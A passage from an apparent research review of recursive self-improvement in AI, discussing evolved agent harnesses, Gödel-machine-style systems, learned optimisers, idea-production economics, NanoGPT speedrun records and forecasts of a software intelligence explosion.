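| ALE-Bench | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent matched or beat the human-built agent on all four benchmarks, although the tasks used for selection included nothing like weather forecasting. This result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the later rewrites added little. On three of the benchmarks, all or nearly all of the gain came by step 47, and the last two accepted rewrites produced a clear improvement only on ALE-Bench. Some tasks may have had little room left for improvement. On WeatherBench 2, for example, both evolved agents made the same family of changes to the weather model in every run.

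The rewritten agent wastes less of its budget. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring program, whereas the rewritten one divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have done well. Every five steps it also tries a different strategy on the best program so far. Its prompts contain a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history that the starting agent included. By the end of a run, this typically made them 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on two of the other benchmarks, so the same money could pay for more steps.

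Srikanth and colleagues also found an unexpected improvement in the fast routines the agents wrote for chips. Some routines looked fast in an isolated test but lost most of their advantage, or crashed, in a real training program. This happened in 55 per cent of cases with the starting agent and 32 per cent with the final one, even though the outer loop had never rewarded the agents for avoiding it.

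All these gains came from changes to the harness. The agent in the outer loop always ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents ran on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash during selection. A better harness can help as much as a better model. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. But on MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5. Rewriting the harness can't give the underlying model knowledge or skills it lacks, so AIDE² provides little evidence about how many rounds of improvement are possible in the network itself.

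The human-built agent also proposed every rewrite in the eight-day run, so by the definition above the run was successive improvement, not recursive self-improvement. The improved research agents were better at the inner loop's tasks, but none of them was used to improve its successor.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately in an *ignition test*, which compared the agent from step 47 with the human-built agent in the outer loop. Both started by rewriting the step-47 agent, and each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent in the outer loop and 0.782 with the human-built one. The evolved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the team considers the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

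### STOP and the Gödel machines

Several earlier systems did let the improved program make the next improvement. Most of them draw on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. It rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible for real AI systems, so the practical versions test whether a rewrite is beneficial instead of proving it.

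STOP, published by Zelikman and colleagues in 2024, is one of the simplest self-improving systems. Its improver is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is a program too, it can take its own code as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that self-improvement needs a minimum of intelligence to keep going, but it is weak evidence for a sharp threshold because the comparison involved only a few models.

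*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a full coding agent. The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the modified agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Like AlphaEvolve, the system also keeps weaker versions to avoid dead ends.

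After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20.0 per cent. In a separate run, the score on the Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These gains average about 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points per iteration. The full system also beat two controls. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the improver never got better. In the other, the system kept only its latest agent. The first comparison suggests that letting the improver change was useful. As in AIDE², the language model's weights stayed fixed. The team left training new models to future work because it takes so much computation.

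The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself. Wang and colleagues challenged this with a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do, so their system chooses agents by estimating the success of each one's whole line of descent. This is a more direct measure of the ability to improve, but it doesn't guarantee lasting gains. In tests for a rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, the harness that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced lost 3.4 points on the held-out benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The Mendel Gödel Machine's accuracy rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the tasks it used for selection, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks.

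A stronger model is not always a better improver either. In *RSI-Env* (2026), a model had 30 hours to improve itself, and two stronger models, Sol and Astra, each had the same time to improve a copy of it. When the goal was to improve a particular ability, the model's own version scored higher than both of theirs on tests of science, factual knowledge and work at a computer terminal. With more general instructions, Astra's version scored 60.0 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 56.7 for the model's own. The comparison measures persistence as well as skill, because the stronger models often stopped early, and this may partly explain why they did not always do better. In the runs with these two kinds of goal, Sol used little more than one hour and Astra between four and seven, while the model improving itself used at least 24.

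All these systems also need a control that uses the same amount of computation to make more attempts. *Dalek* reports that a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues ran this control and found that automatic changes to the harness did not consistently beat it and carried over poorly to new tasks. With more computation, the original agent might therefore have matched some of a self-improving agent's gains.

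### Optimisers that train themselves

Recursive loops below the level of the harness are much rarer. Self-training changes a model's weights, but its gains usually shrink within a few rounds, and AI4AI-Bench tests only one round of changes to a training algorithm. A *learned optimiser* offers a cleaner example. In ordinary gradient descent, people choose the rule that turns a gradient into a change to the weights. A learned optimiser replaces this rule with a small network f, which has weights θ of its own:

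w ← w + f_θ(∇L(w))

Researchers normally use a standard rule such as Adam to adjust θ until f trains other networks well. In 2021, Metz and colleagues removed the standard rule and let learned optimisers adjust their own weights:

θ ← θ + f_θ(∇M(θ))

Here M(θ) is the loss that other networks reach when f trains them. The optimisers started with random weights, so at first they were bad at training anything, including themselves. Population-based training kept a group of them and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Progress started slowly but sped up, because each improvement also made the optimisers better at training themselves.

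In this case, one improvement did make the next one easier, and the improvements were in the network's weights. But an optimiser with random weights has a great deal of room to improve, and the acceleration can't continue past the best rule that a small network can represent. The Stanford comparison of training algorithms also suggests that a well-tuned standard rule is already close to the best known one. A feedback loop can therefore speed up progress while a system catches up with existing methods, but produce little improvement after that.

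### Comparing an old improver with a new one

Suppose that the first round of a run gains 10 points and the second gains 9. The improver may have got worse, or it may have got better while the system became harder to improve. The run can't distinguish between these explanations, because the old improver worked only on the old system and the new improver only on the new one. Someone has to swap them, as in this invented example:

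| Gain in one round | Old improver | New improver |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10 | 15 |
| New system | 6 | 9 |

An ordinary run measures only the 10 and the 9. From the other two numbers, we can see that the new improver gains 1.5 times as much as the old one on either system, but that either improver gains only 0.6 times as much on the new system as on the old one. Since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, the gains shrink even though the new improver is better. Premise 5 depends on the product of these two factors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the state of the system always determines which improver works on it, no number of ordinary runs can provide the other two numbers.

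The deciding experiment would give an old and a new improver identical copies of a starting system and the same budget, then test the resulting systems on tasks that neither improver had used. It would repeat this with many random seeds and with both old and new starting systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also recommends a comparison in which both improvers learn from the same data, since a new improver may have an advantage only because it collected better data. It warns, too, that a new improver may work only with the system it developed alongside. A less precise control freezes the improver for a whole run. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains that this control can show that revising the improver helped, but not which acquired knowledge led to the useful revision.

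An experiment needs about 16 runs for each improver to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical variation between runs. Detecting half that difference takes about 64 runs each. Srikanth and colleagues did three runs each, so they could reliably detect only a difference more than twice as large as the variation between runs. At the speed of their main run, 50 proposals take about four days, so the 32 runs needed to compare two improvers would take nearly 130 days one after another. A large laboratory could do them in parallel, but Weco considered even a few more runs too expensive.

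Few teams have tried this comparison. Chen, Zhu and Zheng audited 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four had compared an earlier and a later improver with the same starting system and budget. One was STOP, whose improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The new improver did better in the other three, Sivia, MASS and MetaRSI. The result for MASS is less convincing, because the same model acted as agent, judge and improver, and two benchmarks that checked answers by running code showed no gain.

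The revised version of *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, is dated after the audit's cut-off and adds another test. The team extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could also rewrite its improver, the procedure for proposing changes. The system first evolved on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. The team then gave the evolved improver a new task, marking answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the same simple marking agent, the evolved improver raised accuracy by 62 percentage points in 50 iterations, while the original improver's median gain over five runs was zero.

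This is strong evidence that the improver had become better. It had learned to record its results and keep notes on what had worked, and these habits were useful in a new field. But part of the gain came from fixing a simple fault. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, which the original improver usually failed to fix. The advantage also faded in longer runs, where both systems could keep rewriting their improvers. After 200 iterations, the system that began with the evolved agent reached 64 per cent and the one that began from scratch reached 61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier improvements had saved time, but the team couldn't show that they had raised the system's final score.

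MetaRSI gives the clearest measurement of one of the two factors in premise 5. It compares an original improver with an updated one, each working on a copy of the same system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, about 1.5 times as much. If that ratio held in later rounds, gains would keep growing as long as the same improver could add more than about 68 per cent as much to each new system as to the one before it. The comparison used only one starting system, so it doesn't measure how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

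## How fast returns to algorithmic research diminish

Economists can estimate how quickly improvements get harder to find by comparing how much research a field has done over its history with how much it has achieved. Ideas get harder to find in almost every field they have examined, which supports premise 4. Premise 5 depends on how much harder they get.

### The idea-production model

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that when A doubles, a developer needs half the computation to reach the same performance. Let R stand for research input, such as the number of researchers at work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

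growth rate of A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Twice as many researchers rarely make progress twice as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. If λ = 0.6, doubling their number makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. If β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows the same researchers' progress by 29 per cent. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that β is greater than zero.

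If research input R keeps doubling at a steady rate, efficiency A eventually grows at a steady rate too, where the benefit of more research, R^λ, grows as fast as the difficulty, A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research input. This ratio is the returns parameter r. Cumulative input eventually doubles as often as R does, so r is the same whether we count doublings of R or of cumulative input.

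Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table compares two cases in which λ = 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

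| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
| First three doublings | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| First ten doublings | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
| Tenth doubling alone | 6.4 months | 2.5 years |

Premise 4 is true in both columns, but premise 5 is true only in the second. It would be hard to tell early on which column describes the real world, because the two columns are only about six months apart after three doublings.

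The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 99.3 per cent as long as the last, so nobody would notice the acceleration for decades.

The assumption that R grows in proportion to A is also optimistic. Estimates of A usually concern the computation needed to train a network, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computation needed to run one. Under the compute-optimal rule, halving the training computation shrinks the network by only about 30 per cent, so the same chips could run 1.4 times as many copies. But the company could instead use the saving to train a more capable system, which might be worth more than extra copies. The model also ignores the chips the AI researchers would need for experiments.

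### Estimates of r in other fields

The method comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020). In its simplest form, it divides the growth rate of a field's output by the growth rate of its research input.

Their best-known example is the computer chip. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end this took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start. An 18-fold increase is only about 4 doublings of effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. Returns to chip research clearly diminished, as premise 4 requires, but were still far above the level at which a feedback loop would speed up. The 18-fold increase is therefore not proof that progress is coming to a halt, though people often cite it as such.

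The economy as a whole looks very different. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, so the simple method gives r = 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate was about 0.32. If algorithmic research behaved like this, premise 5 would hold.

Erdil and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model to the same productivity data and got r = 0.25, but their main concern is how fragile such estimates are. Because research and productivity rose together so steadily, the 66 yearly changes in the data carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. When the team refitted the model to resampled data, some of the fits implied that more research slows progress. The standard error for r was 0.06 with those fits excluded, but including them left the estimate with no useful precision.

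Software should be a closer comparison. Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.8 for Stockfish, the open-source chess program. Their central estimates for several other kinds of software, including image recognition, were above 1, but they had too little data to rule out values below 1.

Even for chess, it's hard to decide what counts as research input. One could count only the people who work on leading chess programs, or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in the input lowers the estimate of r. Neither count includes the computation that programmers used to test their changes. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, so an estimate based only on earlier years would have missed the largest single gain.

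### How fast language models have become more efficient

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied a similar approach to language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms act like extra computation, and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

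Later estimates are mostly higher. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues combined many benchmarks into one scale of ability and measured how much less computation newer models needed to reach the same score. Their estimate was above the 2024 figure, though broadly consistent with it. In the same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that the gain might be as high as 60-fold a year, which would halve the computation needed every two months.

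Much of the gap between these figures arises because they measure different things. Scher measured how much computation a later model needs to match an earlier model's benchmark scores. The later model may need less because it learned from a stronger teacher or from data that resemble the tests, rather than because its architecture or training algorithm is better. The Densing Law has the same weakness. The estimates based on loss are more relevant to premise 4.

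If efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is simply the doubling time of research input divided by the halving time of the computation needed. The range that Ho and colleagues gave in 2024 leads to these values:

| Research input doubles every | Computation halves every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | r = 1.7 | r = 3.0 | r = 4.8 |
| 1 year | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
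| 7 months | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The first two rows might represent the number of researchers, under different guesses about how fast the field has grown. The last row represents chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The row is only a rough guide, because research uses only part of that stock and the estimate covers a later period than most of Ho's models.

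The table shows why informed people disagree about r. Given the same record of progress, someone who thinks progress depends mainly on talented researchers will get a value well above 1, while someone who thinks it depends mainly on experiments will get one closer to 1 or below it. In a 2025 forecast, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. These figures are more a judgement about weak evidence than a measurement, and on them premise 5 could easily be true or false.

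### Gains that grow with scale

A single annual rate implies that each improvement increases efficiency by the same factor in small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Estimates by Ho and colleagues implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main improvements from small models one at a time and found that they accounted for a factor of less than 10. Other improvements described in the literature contributed another factor of less than 10.

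The team found most of the missing gain when it trained models of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older architecture it replaced, grew with the amount of computation, while most other improvements gave about the same gain at every size. After allowing for this, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the scale of the leading models, most of it from the switch to the transformer. The gain from Chinchilla's balance between network size and training text also grew with scale.

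Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of only 155-fold over the same years for training runs of about 10¹⁸ operations, which are tiny by current standards. That is 1.58-fold a year, compared with about 2.2-fold for the larger figure.

A small difference in exponents is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the avoidable part of an old architecture's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training, and a new architecture's falls in proportion to C^(−0.06). If the two do equally well at 10¹⁶ operations, the old one needs (C/10¹⁶)^0.2 times as much computation to match the new one. Compare this with a trick that always halves the computation needed:

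| Operations in the training run | Advantage of the new architecture | Advantage of the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 10²¹ | 10 times | 2 times |
| 10²⁴ | 40 times | 2 times |

A five-minute trial on one modern chip performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations. A search that relied on such trials would choose the trick and discard the architecture, even though the architecture is worth 20 times as much in a run slightly larger than Chinchilla's. Small trials can also overstate the benefit of a change. In the Stanford comparison of training algorithms, the advantage of the best ones over AdamW shrank as the models grew.

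Testing every promising design at two or three sizes would help. In the example, a search that also ran trials at 10¹⁸ operations would show the new architecture's advantage rising. But the extra trials need ten times as much compute, and noise between runs can easily hide a difference of 0.01 in an exponent. Searches with small models can therefore find many improvements and still miss those that have mattered most. A falling rate of gains in such a search is only weak evidence that a field is running out of ideas.

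The same finding makes r harder to estimate, because if one architecture produced most of a decade's progress, the average rate for that decade depends heavily on a single event. It also suggests that the feedback loop would be weaker than the historical record implies. Part of the measured growth in efficiency came from developers using the transformer with more and more computation, where its advantage is larger. A company whose AI researchers worked on a fixed number of chips would not get that part of the growth. It would have to find new improvements that help at its present scale, and those have historically arrived more slowly than the overall measured rate suggests.

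### The NanoGPT speed records

The best public record of successive improvements to one training program comes from a contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 nats on held-out web text as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The models have about 124 million weights, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Contestants may change the architecture, the update rule and almost everything else in the program, but not the stream of text. They must submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

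The starting point was a program by Karpathy that took 45 minutes. According to METR (2026), 36 people had contributed to 77 records by March 2026, the last of which took 1.43 minutes. The chart shows how much each record cut the previous time, with one block for every 2 per cent and the later records averaged.

```
Record   Date            Cut in training time
 2       Jun 2024        ███████████████   30%
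 3       Oct 2024        ██████████        21%
 4       Oct 2024        █████             10%
 5       Oct 2024        ████████████████  32%
 6       Oct 2024        ███████           14%
 7       Oct 2024        ████               8%
 8       Nov 2024        █████             10%
 9       Nov 2024        ████████████      24%
10       Nov 2024        ██                 5%
11       Nov 2024        ████               8%
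12       Nov 2024        ███████████████   30%
13       Nov 2024        ████               7%
14       Dec 2024        ███                5%
15       Dec 2024        █████             10%
16       Dec 2024        ██                 4%
17       Dec 2024        ███                6%
18       Jan 2025        ██                 5%
19       Jan 2025        ████               8%
20       Jan 2025        ██                 5%
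21       Jan 2025        █                  2%
22–77    to Mar 2026     █                  1.3% on average
```

Gains per record fell steeply, as premise 4 predicts. The record stayed near three minutes through the first half of 2025, but began to fall again in July.

| Period | Record time in minutes | Time needed to halve it at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| May to November 2024 | 45 to 5.03 | under 2 months |
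| November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.03 to 2.93 | about 3 months |
| February to July 2025 | about 3 throughout | – |
| July to October 2025 | about 3 to 2.33 | 8 or 9 months |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.33 to 1.43 | about 7 months |

(A change to the timing rules added about four seconds to the record in February 2025.)

The plateau ended without a breakthrough. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) lists 16 changes, each saving between half a second and 4 seconds. One updated the largest tables of weights only on every second step. Another mixed a little of the previous token directly into each token, because using attention to look back one position is wasteful. Most of the changes came from the post's author, who had been studying language models in their spare time for about six months. This weakens the view that the remaining ideas had become very hard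 to find, and it is at least as likely that few people had been looking for them.

Some of the gains look useless outside the contest. The program ran faster with 56 or 72 of one kind of adjustable number than with 64, probably because of how the chips read their memory, though the cause is uncertain.

We can estimate r crudely by assuming that every record took the same effort. Between the 5th new record and the 20th, cumulative effort doubled twice and the training time halved 2.2 times, so r was about 1.1. Between the 20th and the 76th, effort nearly doubled twice, but the time halved only 1.1 times, so r was about 0.55. By this estimate, r fell from above the threshold to below it. The assumption of equal effort is doubtful, though. METR points out that the list of records includes only ideas that worked, and nobody counted the failures. If contestants had begun to submit smaller improvements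 that each took less work, the true r would have fallen by less.

METR also classified where the ideas came from, with help from an AI system. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it another 1.6 times faster. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research, and returns fell when contestants had used most of it and had to find their own ideas.

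This also explains why progress looks so much faster in the contest than in the field. The contest's 31-fold gain in 22 months works out to more than sixfold a year. But Gundlach treats it as progress on GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and spread over the seven years since then, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year. That is very close to his team's estimate for small models, though he warns that the match may be partly a coincidence. He also estimates that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, and that faster code added a factor of only about 1.1.

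Training costs show a similar pattern. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculated that the cost of training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach estimates that cheaper chips account for a factor of about 10. Excluding that factor, the cost fell about 1.8-fold a year, which includes any gains from better data.

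The most useful result for the engineers with the billion-weight model may be the reduction in training text. Jordan reports that the three-minute program reached the target loss after 0.73 billion tokens, while Karpathy's original needed 10 billion. With a better architecture and training algorithm, a network of nearly the same size learned to predict text equally well from about a fourteenth as much of it. The comparison uses a fixed and fairly high loss, so the reduction could be smaller for a network trained close to its limit.

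Some improvements carry over to larger models. Muon, the update rule behind the third record, has since helped to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Jordan also enlarged the October 2024 program to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the time of Jordan's test, the small program was about 3.5 times as fast as its starting point. The two ratios use different measures, but they fit Gundlach's finding that the contest's gains are slightly larger for small models.

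The rules also limit what we can learn about premise 4 from the contest. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by changing how the program divides text into tokens, but the result didn't count because the rules don't allow that change. As with architecture search, some of the decline in returns comes from restricting what can be changed. Gundlach thinks efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude if larger changes to the architecture were allowed, but this is a guess because it depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

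AI agents have begun to contribute. METR found four records up to March 2026 that credited an agent alongside a person. METR classified none of them as deep ideas, but most of the recent human records weren't either, and four cases are too few for a comparison. One agent discovered that one of the program's settings was having no effect, a fault that people had overlooked for months.

A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes and concentrates on the update rule. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs on this track by 18 AI models working without human help. In 8.7 days, the best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting program and the human record. It made about half of that progress in the first 24 hours, and the rest took nearly eight times as long.

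Prime Intellect found that agents in earlier runs were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to produce new ideas and relied on human records to keep improving. This weakness would matter mainly in a mature project, because imported and adapted ideas account for about a 20-fold gain in METR's breakdown of the main contest.

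## What this implies for rapid capability gains

Premise 6, the argument's conclusion, is that rapid gains are unlikely. Testing it requires a measure of "rapid". In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, could fit into one year once AI systems do all AI research. Assuming the number of chips stays fixed, they put the chance of at least three years' progress at about 60 per cent, and the chance of at least ten years' progress at about 20 per cent. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but it is detailed enough to show which assumptions matter most.

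### Many researchers on the same chips

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that a company with fully automated research would not have to wait for new chips. Better training algorithms, data and harnesses all get more out of the chips it already has, and the company can run copies of its AI system on the chips that trained it.

Suppose training took 10²⁸ operations over 100 days. The company's chips can then perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the AI system needs about that many operations a second to work at a person's speed, the company can run more than a million copies at once.

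If the number of researchers rose sharply, progress would speed up by a much smaller factor, and the researchers would also have to compete for chips to run experiments on. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their formula, the faster thinking speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5, and the larger number of researchers by a further 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Together, these make software improve about 15 times as fast, although research labour has risen 900-fold. After comparing this with other estimates, including the guesses of five AI researchers, they chose an 8-fold speed-up as their central estimate.

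What happens after this initial jump depends on the returns parameter r, since progress speeds up further only if r is above 1. From the historical record, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing, and put the chance of accelerating progress at between 30 and 60 per cent. Davidson and Houlden reached their central value of 1.2 through a series of adjustments:

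| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Prompts, fine-tuning and harnesses improve too | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing in number | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over | 1.2 |

Only the first number comes from a fitted model, and the rest depend heavily on judgement. Without the second step, the final value would be about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

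But progress can slow down and still be rapid. In an example by Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of AI software takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, which they consider roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and chips together.

Davidson and Houlden's central values lead to a similar conclusion. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Suppose the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings. Software has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling after an eightfold speed-up takes 11 days.

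| Doubling | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| 1st | 11 days |
| 7th | 10 days |
| 15th | 14 days |
| 22nd | 41 days |

The 22 doublings take about 11 months. At the recent pace they would have taken five and a half years. Davidson and Houlden would count that as nearly three years of overall progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to extra computation. Nearly all of the speed comes from putting so many researchers to work at once. The feedback loop never shortens a doubling by more than about a tenth, and it has stopped helping by the eighth doubling.

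So premise 6 could be false even if premise 5 is true. A sceptic would do better to dispute the initial eightfold speed-up, which depends on how much a company can achieve with many more researchers but the same number of chips.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They describe research effort F with a standard economic formula:

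F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computation available for research, L is the amount of research labour, and γ is the weight on computation. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), which is the form Davidson and Houlden use. If the two inputs have equal weight and labour rises 900-fold while computation stays fixed, research effort rises by these amounts:

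| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 300-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers is below 1, a shortage of computation limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then accelerate from software alone only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which they think is fairly implausible.

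To estimate σ, they collected data on wages, chip prices, staff numbers and computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more computation per employee when computation gets cheaper relative to wages, it can probably substitute computation for employees easily. This method gave a σ of 2.58. They then repeated the estimate assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's leading model. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because the leading models have grown so quickly. The new estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

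The two estimates are close to opposite extremes, and the data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024. That figure and the assumed ratio may not count the same things, and a constant error in the ratio would not change σ. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

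Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of that level. If they always need experiments near the size of the leading model, and the company uses the better algorithms to train a stronger leading model, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise.

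They also expect AI researchers to learn more from each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, stopping uninformative runs early and predicting the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. However, those predictions were for larger versions of an established design, and the ranking of new designs can change with scale.

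Gundlach found that the most valuable improvements help more at larger scale, which is a further problem for a company with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which better algorithms stop helping once they exceed what the available training computation can use. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep buying chips. A company that could not buy more would have a reason to look for algorithms that improve smaller runs. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, since the leading companies have had little reason to search for them.

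### Training runs and generations

A new architecture or pretraining method usually helps only after a company has trained a model with it. Suppose a training run takes three months and uses all the company's training chips. The company can then train at most four generations of models a year, no matter how many AI researchers it has, though more researchers could put more improvements into each generation.

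The company could use some of its gains to shorten the runs. Suppose its researchers double training efficiency during every run. If the company puts the whole gain into better models, each generation gets the equivalent of twice as much training as the last. From the second run onwards, it could instead make each run a quarter shorter than the one before. Each generation would then get the equivalent of 1.5 times as much training as the last, because its run would be three-quarters as long and twice as efficient.

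| Months since the start | Fixed runs: generations finished | Equivalent training | Shorter runs: generations finished | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 times | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 | 2 | 4 times | 2 | 3 times |
| 9 | 3 | 8 times | 4 | 7 times |
| 11 | 3 | 8 times | 8 | 34 times |

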